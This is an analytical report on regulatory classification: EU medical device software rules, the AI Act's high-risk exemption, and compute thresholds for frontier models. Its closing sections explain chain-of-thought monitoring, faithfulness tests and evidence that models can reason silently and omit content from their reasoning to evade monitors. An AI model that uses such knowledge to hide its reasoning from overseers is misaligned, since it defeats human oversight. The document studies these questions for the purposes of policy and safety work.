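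The Medical Device Coordination Group revised its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, on 17 June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes but several useful clarifications, including that the guidance explicitly covers AI. The class of a piece of software still depends on its intended purpose. The group also added an example of class I software, and the examples now include a program that supports conception and an app that helps people with a communication disorder.

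Some consultants welcomed the new example as proof that class I still exists for software, but OpenRegulatory called the class I situation "a mess", as it had been in 2020. It has also claimed that a company could probably sell class I software in Hamburg that the authorities in Berlin would not accept. This is one consultancy's impression, but the Commission also cites inconsistent classification of similar products as a reason for reform. If officials in two cities disagree about the same app, a company that follows the more lenient view can't fairly be accused of understating the app's risk.

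### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11. The European Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The proposal is not yet law, and Covington noted that it would take effect only if Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, formally adopted it.

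The new rule would cover software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. This software would be in class I by default and in a higher class depending on the patient's situation. The rule would also change the wording from harm that a decision "may cause" to a "risk of causing" harm. RAPS reported that, according to a Commission official, the aim was to match the class to clinical risk and avoid moving software up unnecessarily.

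Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's 2025 proposal would move any software to a lower class. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that would get a lower class and so no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as mostly confirming that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above. Bristows reviewed each category and concluded that none would change class.

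The Commission clearly intends some software to move to a lower class. Its cost document mentions reclassifying functions whose risk lies mainly in providing information, but gives no estimate of the savings. Bristows may still be right about the wording, since a small probability of death is arguably a "risk" too. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, an industry position paper, argues that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" all remain too open to interpretation. This vagueness would give companies room to argue for class I and leave those trying to comply unsure how to classify their software.

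Other parts of the proposal could affect understatement more, because they would make class IIa cheaper. Manufacturers with a good record could have audits every two years instead of annually. Notified bodies would stop assessing the design of class IIa devices and review technical files after certification only when they had a reason. The Commission expects this last change to save about EUR 1.1 billion a year across all devices.

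A smaller cost gap between classes I and IIa reduces what a manufacturer can gain by choosing the wrong class, but it also means that a correct classification brings less scrutiny. TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members sell independent testing, warned on the day of the committee vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose business, but the objection is reasonable for software whose errors lie in its design.

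### WHOOP and the wellness label

The main American dispute is about whether a product counts as a medical device. WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep, exercise and recovery. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates the wearer's systolic and diastolic pressure once a day. WHOOP presented this as wellness information. American law excludes software that promotes a healthy lifestyle from device regulation if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, and the FDA's policy is also not to regulate low-risk wellness products.

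On 14 July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature. The agency argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, however the company labels the feature. It also denied that the feature was low-risk. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure might put off seeing a doctor if the estimate wrongly appears normal.

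WHOOP kept the feature available and replied that the FDA was overstepping its authority by treating a wellness feature as a medical device. It compared blood pressure with other measurements that wearables already report, such as breathing rate and heart rate variability. The comparison is partly sound, since doctors use those measurements too. But blood pressure is much more closely linked to a disease, because doctors diagnose high blood pressure directly from the two numbers the feature estimates.

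The FDA's January 2026 revision of its general wellness guidance favoured WHOOP's view. A non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its manufacturer intends the estimate solely for wellness. It must not claim to diagnose a disease, replace a cleared device or guide treatment, and numbers that resemble clinical readings need validation. Whether a feature qualifies still depends on its claims and evidence.

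The letter judged the feature by what it does, while the guidance gives much more weight to what the company says the feature is for. The new approach is easier for companies to predict, but it rewards careful wording. A wearer who sees "150/95" can look up the meaning in seconds, even if the app never mentions high blood pressure.

### Understatement, disagreement or error

To prove understatement, a regulator would have to show that a company described its product incorrectly and chose that description to qualify for a tier with lighter requirements. None of these cases meets that standard.

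| Case | What the company claimed | What happened | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer apps under the old directive | Class I | The directive allowed it | Lawful, but the class was too low for the function |
| Dermanostic | Class I | Two courts disagreed | Disputed reading |
| OnlineDoctor | Transitional rules applied | It sought class IIa certification | Lawful on its own account |
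| WHOOP | Not a medical device | The FDA objected, then relaxed its policy | Disputed reading |

None is a proven honest error either. If the appeal court was right, Dermanostic may have made an honest error, but the court did not have to decide what the company believed, because a German court can stop unfair competition without finding that anyone acted deliberately or carelessly.

The absence of proven cases is only weak evidence that companies classify their products honestly. Disputes reach the courts when the law is unclear and both sides think they can win. If a company has plainly put its product in the wrong class, it may quietly withdraw the product after a letter from the authorities, or nobody may notice the error. Manufacturers also word a device's intended purpose with classification in mind, and outsiders rarely see the drafts.

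Delays in the EU are another innocent explanation for low classes. When the regulation took effect, there were very few notified bodies, and Bristows reports that they had little experience with software because manufacturers had previously certified it themselves. The number of notified bodies had grown to 51 by December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Legislators also extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the class. A researcher who found a diagnostic app still in class I in 2026 would therefore have to check when it first went on sale before calling the class wrong.

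Many companies also seek heavier regulation than the minimum they could obtain. OnlineDoctor sought class IIa certification, and WHOOP obtained FDA clearance for a heart-rhythm feature sold with the same wristband as its blood pressure estimates. In September 2025, two months after the letter to WHOOP, Apple obtained FDA clearance for a watch feature that warns of possible high blood pressure. Clearance lets a company make medical claims, which can persuade customers and doctors.

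Reimbursement may also lead developers to prefer device status to a wellness label. German health insurers cover certain apps on prescription, but only if they are medical devices. Apps in class I, the lowest class, can also qualify, so the incentive encourages companies to accept regulation but not to seek a higher class.

Companies that dislike their device's class can also lobby openly to change the rules. The Commission received 427 responses to its consultation on the reform, nearly half of them from businesses, and the main request about software was to allow it into the low-risk class. Lobbying for a lower class is slower than understating a device's risk, but it is legal and also helps every competitor.

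### What carries over to AI

The AI Act's product route to high-risk status covers medical AI only if device law requires outside approval, which class IIa software generally needs and class I software does not. A developer that gets its diagnostic model into class I would therefore avoid review by a notified body and, unless the use is also listed in Annex III, the AI Act's high-risk duties. This link between device class and AI duties may not last, because the December 2025 proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. TÜV-Verband has warned against exempting devices from the Act.

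Rule 11 also gives AI legislators a better model for an influence test than the New York and Californian hiring rules. If a company successfully argues that its software only informs a doctor, the software moves to a lower class, but the company still has to involve a notified body. Under the hiring rules, the same argument can remove every duty. A legislator could reduce the duties for a recruitment tool with little influence while still requiring a basic technical file. The Hamburg case shows the problem with setting that minimum too high, because an app that only forwards photographs had to meet the same standard as one that interprets them.

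European legislators moved thousands of products into a class that required outside review before there were enough reviewers, and then had to postpone the deadlines repeatedly. An AI law that relied on outside assessors would have the same problem if it suddenly put many more systems under its heavier duties.

Other features of device regulation carry over to AI less well. Even a class I manufacturer has to keep a technical file, which an inspector can consult if they suspect the device is in the wrong class. Outside the AI Act's high-risk tier there may be no file, so a wrong classification would be harder to discover and would save the company more.

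Medical buyers also differ from most buyers of AI. Hospitals, doctors and insurers often want clinical evidence before they use a product, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to seek certification. An employer choosing recruitment software has less reason to demand comparable evidence, and rejected applicants have no say in the purchase. Understatement could therefore be more common in hiring than the device cases suggest.

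Device classes cannot show whether companies would simplify their models to get lighter duties, because neither the EU nor the American classes depend on opacity. The nearest evidence would come from the Cures Act exclusion, which exempts some software from FDA device regulation if a doctor can review its reasoning. A useful study would compare products sold under that exclusion with products submitted to the FDA, and check whether the excluded ones use simpler models or just come with longer explanations.

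## The dispute over the EU AI Act's exemption for minor influence

Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system whose use is listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider applies this test itself and needs no approval before it starts selling. Campaign groups called the exemption a loophole while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In 2025 and 2026, the EU institutions argued over whether exempt systems should still have to appear in a public register.

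### How the exemption arose

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption. Every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, so a program that booked job interviews could have been subject to the same duties as one that chose whom to interview. In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version, proposed in June 2023, would have made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

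Amnesty International and 117 other organisations asked legislators to reject these changes and return to the Commission's text. Their main objection was that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They also expected authorities to lack the resources to check these decisions, countries to interpret "high-risk" differently, and responsible developers to lose out to unscrupulous ones.

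If lawmakers had returned to the 2021 text, providers would still have classified their own systems by deciding whether each system's purpose was on the list. The exemption adds a vaguer decision about how much the system influences outcomes. A product's sales material usually shows that it is meant for recruitment, but its influence on recruiters is much harder to judge.

The case for an exemption is that many tools in sensitive fields perform trivial tasks. The Commission's cost study put a technical file at EUR 4,800, almost half the cost of a scheduling program developed for EUR 10,000, though a simple program should need a shorter file. Job applicants would gain little from the file, because the program does not affect who gets the job. An exemption can also encourage vendors to reduce their tools' influence on decisions. A vendor that removes the ranking from its recruitment tool and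 leaves the choice to recruiters can qualify for lighter duties, whereas under the 2021 proposal the heavier duties would still have applied.

Negotiators agreed on the final version in December 2023 and kept the exemption. They replaced the advance notification Parliament had proposed with four conditions, a written assessment and registration, so authorities have no fixed period to examine each claim to the exemption.

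### The four conditions

*Article 6* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

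| Condition | Exempt example | Change that would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the pupils |
| Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
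| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the claim |

The condition on patterns allows AI systems the largest role. A system can flag that an official's decision departs from earlier ones, and the official may then change it. But someone has to review the case properly, which the Commission takes to mean re-examining everything that went into the original decision as well as the system's output.

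The wording alone does not make clear how the general test relates to the four conditions. According to the European Commission, the provider does not assess risk separately from the conditions. A system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains, and one that meets none is high-risk however harmless it seems. The Commission also says that providers should read the conditions narrowly and with the general test in mind. In its view, a system materially influences a decision if it affects the decision's substance and thereby its outcome.

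The Act's test is easier to check than New York's. An inspector can see from a product's functions whether it ranks people, but would have to visit each employer to learn how much weight recruiters give the ranking. However, the Act's conditions measure influence only indirectly. Suppose a program files 200 applications in alphabetical order and a recruiter opens only the first 40. The order has determined who gets considered, yet the program would probably be exempt because filing documents is a procedural task.

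A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for the exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict how well they will work is. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions. The tool could meet the condition on detecting decision-making patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

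Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which removes much of what the campaigners feared. Their statement mentioned systems that assess creditworthiness and evaluate job-seekers, and such systems nearly always profile people. The exemption therefore mostly covers software that handles documents, appointments and finished decisions. But the campaigners' objection to self-classification still applies, because the provider also decides whether its own system profiles anyone.

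### What an exempt provider still owes

An exemption removes the high-risk duties of both the provider and the deployer. It also removes the right to an explanation under Article 86, although people keep their rights under the GDPR. An employer therefore benefits from its vendor's claim to an exemption and has little reason to question it. The Commission encourages deployers to check the register before they buy, but does not require them to.

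The provider must write down its assessment before it sells the system and give the assessment to national authorities on request. The European Commission expects the document to describe the system's purpose, explain which listed use it falls under, state which condition for exemption it meets and why, and explain why it does not profile anyone. The Commission's list does not include test results, so an inspector needs the product itself to check the provider's claims.

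Under Article 80, an authority that has sufficient reason to doubt a provider's claim to the exemption evaluates the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and take corrective action. It can fine a provider that misses the deadline or that misclassified the system to avoid the duties. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

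A vendor with a turnover of EUR 10 million therefore risks a fine of at most EUR 300,000, the amount used in the earlier cost model. In practice, understatement could be profitable even above that model's 10% threshold, because the authority may set a lower fine, and a provider that claims it made an honest mistake may only have to comply late.

To prove intent, the authority would need evidence that contradicts the written assessment, such as an internal email or a sales presentation. The assessment helps because it commits the provider to one description of the product. Misleading an authority that asks for information is a separate offence with a lower maximum fine.

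### The fight over the register

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems, though they would still have had to write the assessment justifying the exemption. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU institutions' own data processing, objected in a joint opinion. They warned that the change would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

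Legislators kept the register but, as a concession to the Commission, reduced the information that providers have to enter. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Parliament approved the amended law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, although a timeline by the European Parliament's research service dates its adoption to 29 May.

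Keeping the registration requirement was right. An authority cannot ask for an assessment of a system it has never heard of, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows which software the employer used. Registration also costs little. In the 2024 version of the form, the most useful entries for an inspector were the condition that the provider relied on and a short summary of its reasons. An inspector could use them to find recruitment tools that supposedly do preparatory work, then check whether their websites promise to find the best candidates. Anyone who shortens such a form should keep these two entries.

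The register has a serious gap. Providers must register an exempt system only if they accept that its purpose is on the Annex III list. A vendor that calls its recruitment tool "document management software" and denies that it is intended for recruitment registers nothing and writes no assessment. Denying the purpose is bolder than claiming an exemption, but it leaves inspectors much less to check.

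### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and released a draft on 19 May. Companies could comment until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026, so details may still change.

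The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), still expects them to influence company practice and supervisors' expectations. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

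The Commission's firmest position is that a provider cannot move a listed system out of the high-risk tier just by adding human review, because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider that cites it as grounds for an exemption is citing something it would have to do anyway. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence about the system's task, for example that the task is merely preparatory.

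One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is software that checks job applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but the employer may set aside the "high risk" applicants before anyone reads theirs. The software would therefore still be classified as high-risk if an employer gave its staff ten seconds to approve each result, but also if the provider designed a careful review.

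The European Commission considers a product intended for recruitment if the vendor's website shows recruiters choosing candidates with it, even if the terms of service exclude that use. This rule is stricter than the FDA's 2026 wellness guidance, but it works best against vendors that contradict themselves. A vendor that understates its tool's influence in every document may escape notice until somebody examines the product.

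The Commission also wants to judge linked systems as a whole. Otherwise a vendor could divide a recruitment tool into one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and another that orders the results, and claim that each does procedural work. Under the draft, the modules count as a single high-risk system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into such decisions.

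This approach could catch providers that have not tried to evade the rules. Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs, and an employer connects it to another company's ranking tool. The program's provider may not know that it now feeds a ranking. It would be fairer to judge each provider by the combinations of tools it sells, advertises or supports. The Commission's emphasis on intended purpose suggests this test, but the Commission does not state it clearly in its passage on procedural components.

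The Commission does not count scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful", hides any of them or suggests how credible the applicant is. In recruitment, the Commission counts qualitative judgements as well as scores, and a system is covered if it "appreciably influences" the process. If a vendor replaced its scores with summaries that praised some applicants more than others, its system would therefore still be high-risk, though it might fall outside Colorado's law.

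An AI system can influence hiring before anyone applies. The Commission would exempt a program that writes job descriptions using tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter, but not one that chooses the qualifications itself, because qualifications can determine who has a chance of getting the job.

### One CV tool, two descriptions

"Sorting CVs" can describe an exempt system or a high-risk one. The European Commission lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a high-risk use on its overview page, but its draft guidelines exempt software that recognises the information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search.

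Suppose a vendor describes its tool as "sorting documents". A language model extracts each applicant's education and work history, files the CV under the right vacancy and lets recruiters search the results. To classify the tool, the vendor would go through these steps:

1. The tool analyses job applications, which is a listed use.
2. Extracting and filing information is a procedural or preparatory task, so the tool meets a condition.
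3. It does not evaluate applicants, so it does not profile them.
4. It is not part of a larger system that does.

The vendor writes its assessment, registers the tool and has none of the high-risk duties. In the draft, the Commission calls this example a procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The error does not affect the result, since meeting one condition is enough, but the vendor has to decide which condition to name in its assessment.

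The vendor then adds a match score and advertises the tool as "ranking applicants". The tool still analyses job applications, but it now rates how suitable each person is, which is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task. Because it predicts this from personal data, it also profiles applicants, so it could not be exempt even if it met one of the exemption's conditions. The vendor must now meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

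If the vendor keeps the score but goes back to the old description, the tool should remain high-risk. An inspector who opened it would see the scores at once. The difficult cases are functions that fall between filing and ranking:

| What the tool does | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register | Exempt |
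| Lists applicants by years of experience | Unclear |
| Draws up a shortlist from criteria that the recruiter enters | High-risk |
| Shows a match score next to each name | High-risk |

All of these ratings follow the Commission's own examples except the one for years of experience. Sorting applicants by years of experience does not require a prediction, because length of experience is a fact. But it would push applicants with shorter careers to the bottom, where a recruiter might never see them.

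Searching a database is also hard to distinguish from generating a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with a law degree and ten years' experience gets a list of matching applicants. In the Commission's high-risk example, a recruiter enters criteria such as years of experience and educational background, and the tool generates a shortlist. The high-risk tool also looks for people on social media and job boards, which makes it more intrusive, but the Commission bases its classification on the filtering. The final guidelines should explain why filtering a database is treated differently.

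The boundary of the listed use is also uncertain, which could let vendors avoid the register. The Commission suggests that software that only displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use, while software that organises CVs falls within it but is exempt. The two can be almost the same product. Choosing the first description means not having to write an assessment or register, so many vendors will prefer it.

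### Would two assessors agree?

In March 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, published a study that classified 106 company AI systems under the planned Act. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission's cost study had assumed 10%.

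The study is useful evidence that companies would struggle to apply the categories, but its percentages may no longer hold. The assessors worked from drafts, before negotiators agreed on the four conditions, and the sample did not represent all AI systems in use. The final exemption could have made classification harder by adding another question, or easier by giving providers a clear way to classify trivial tools. The Commission's examples should settle some cases, such as interview scheduling.

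A list of unclear systems also does not show how often two assessors would disagree about the same system. Researchers could measure this by giving several assessors the same product descriptions and correcting for agreement by chance, with a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors each rate 20% of systems as high-risk, they will agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Running the test with and without the Commission's guidelines would show whether they improve agreement. If independent experts often disagree about a type of system, an authority enforcing the Act can hardly infer bad faith when a provider puts a system of that type in the lighter tier.

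### What evidence of evasion can exist

No provider can yet have evaded the high-risk duties by misusing Article 6(3), because the duties for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027. Critics therefore have no proven cases to cite, but supporters cannot take this as a sign that providers are honest.

Researchers can already look for signs that vendors are preparing to claim the exemption. They could save copies of vendors' websites every few months and note when a vendor stops describing its tool as "ranking candidates" and starts describing it as "organising applications". To check whether the product has changed along with its description, they could buy access and submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's qualifications. If the stronger applications consistently appear first, the tool is still ranking people. Lobbying records and internal documents could show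 what a vendor intended, but outsiders seldom see internal documents.

The register will show how many recruitment tools claim the exemption, but not what share of all recruitment tools they make up, because it will omit tools whose vendors deny that they fall under the Act's list of high-risk uses. Some older products will also be lawfully absent, because the Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly.

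Authorities could produce the most informative evidence by examining a random sample of registered exemptions and publishing how many were wrong. The results could change the law, since Article 6 allows the Commission to add or modify conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that harmless systems are classed as high-risk, and requires it to delete a condition if such evidence shows that doing so is necessary to protect people. Companies that find the conditions too strict will readily supply evidence about their own products, but applicants who were turned down for a job because of a wrongly exempt tool usually can't supply any because they don't know that the tool existed.

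## General-purpose AI models, where every system is hard to understand

A recruitment vendor can state what its tool is for, but the developer of a large language model usually can't, because customers use the same model to write birthday poems, screen job applications and summarise patients' notes. The EU AI Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model. A recruitment tool that runs on it is high-risk because of its use, but the model itself has no single use from which a regulator could judge its risk.

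An opacity test based on the type of model would put every general-purpose model in the heaviest tier, from a small one that suggests replies on a phone to the most capable on the market, because all of them are large neural networks. A size limit would hardly help, since even the small model has far more parameters than anyone could follow. American bank supervisors avoided this problem by leaving generative AI out of SR 26-2. Legislators in the EU, California and New York instead rely on the amount of computation used in training.

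### Counting training operations

Training compute is the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. The usual estimate for a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach 10²⁶, the same model would have to learn from about 83 trillion tokens.

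This number is convenient for a regulator because the developer can estimate it before the model is finished and can be tested. An inspector can also check it against the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run for 100 days using 40% of that capacity for useful work, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that reported a tenth of that would have to explain the difference.

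The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold is only a first indication of risk, because the provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

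California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law.

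| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the fullest duties | $500 million |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
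| Maximum penalty | EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the developers must disclose

In the EU, some duties apply to all general-purpose models, however much compute was used to train them. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, publish a summary of the training content, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The last duty should help firms like the recruitment provider in the study by Punzi and colleagues, which needed information only the model's developer had.

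Providers of open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the parameters and the model poses no systemic risk. This exemption makes the duties depend slightly on opacity, because publishing the parameters removes secrecy, though not complexity. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

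California's law mainly requires disclosure to the public. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report covering the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state also receives summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. New York requires a similar framework and reports, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

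None of the three laws uses opacity to decide which models it covers. California's comes closest in its list of reportable incidents, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially greater catastrophic risk. But a developer can report only the deception it notices.

### Capable models below the line

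Compute works as a stand-in for risk only if dangerous abilities need a lot of it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less" and points to a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training.

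On those figures, most of the year's Claude models would fall outside California's requirement to report on each new frontier model. A reply to the post argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. In that case, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer and have to publish the safety framework. It also publishes long reports on its models voluntarily, so the public loses little here, but a more secretive company could release an equally capable model and publish nothing about it.

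The European threshold holds up better because it is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is exempt from California's report but is at five times the EU's threshold. That margin will shrink too. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁶ in a year and with less than 10²⁵ in a little over three years.

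Lowering the thresholds would keep such models covered, but it would also cover more small developers and more harmless models. A better remedy is to keep the compute threshold as a presumption and let the regulator add models that perform well on tests, as the EU does. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

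### Avoidance or efficiency

A developer avoids a compute threshold when it chooses a design because of the threshold, for example by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations when more training would have been worth the expense. Training a better model with less compute is not avoidance, because computing is expensive and the developer would do the same if no threshold existed.

Some forms of avoidance are easy to block. California adds the compute for later fine-tuning to the original total, so a developer cannot restart the count by building on its own earlier model. The Commission's guidelines also count operations spent on generating artificial training data. It is harder to address developers moving computing from training to use by letting a smaller model work longer on each question. This can make a model more capable without adding to its training total, but developers also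 do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

A regulator could look for avoidance by comparing how much computation many models used. Avoidance should leave many models just under the threshold and few just above it, while efficiency gains should spread models widely below it. Anthropic states that many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, which, if true, fits efficiency better. Anthropic would also gain little from avoiding a report whose contents it largely publishes already. Other developers have not released comparable figures, so outsiders cannot yet check for bunching across the industry.

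### Written reasoning as a window

Although all these models are opaque, some are easier to oversee than others. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another program, called a monitor, can check this text for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning, actions and other evidence. A system with low monitorability is opaque specifically to the monitor and the staff who review its alerts.

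*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow has to continue through the written text, which serves as working memory. The model therefore needs to write something down on hard tasks. On easier tasks it may still tend to write out its reasoning, but this is a weaker basis for oversight because the model could stop without getting worse at the task.

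The paper had more than 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release it. If readability declined during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version. They did not ask for a fixed minimum score and accepted that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

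Measuring this is harder than counting operations. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it included every step needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. The researchers described the method as a complement to tests in which models deliberately try to evade a monitor, because written reasoning can be easy to follow and sufficient to reach the answer but still omit the model's real reasons.

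Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is not faithful. Researchers can also reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording contained information that a reader could not see.

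Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared 21 possible disclosures and recommended five:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders only |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text matches the model's computation |
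| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone |

Uplift is the most useful of these for judging whether the reasoning is worth protecting. If a monitor catches 60% of planted misbehaviour from a model's actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. But a low uplift could mean either that the reasoning has become uninformative or that monitors have become good at judging actions.

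Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and rated all three companies' reporting as full on uplift and partial on the other four indicators. The companies use different tests, so a reader cannot rank their models. A legal tier would need scores that are comparable across developers.

### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". Unless another source is named, the figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

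AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the gap is large enough to weaken the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted.

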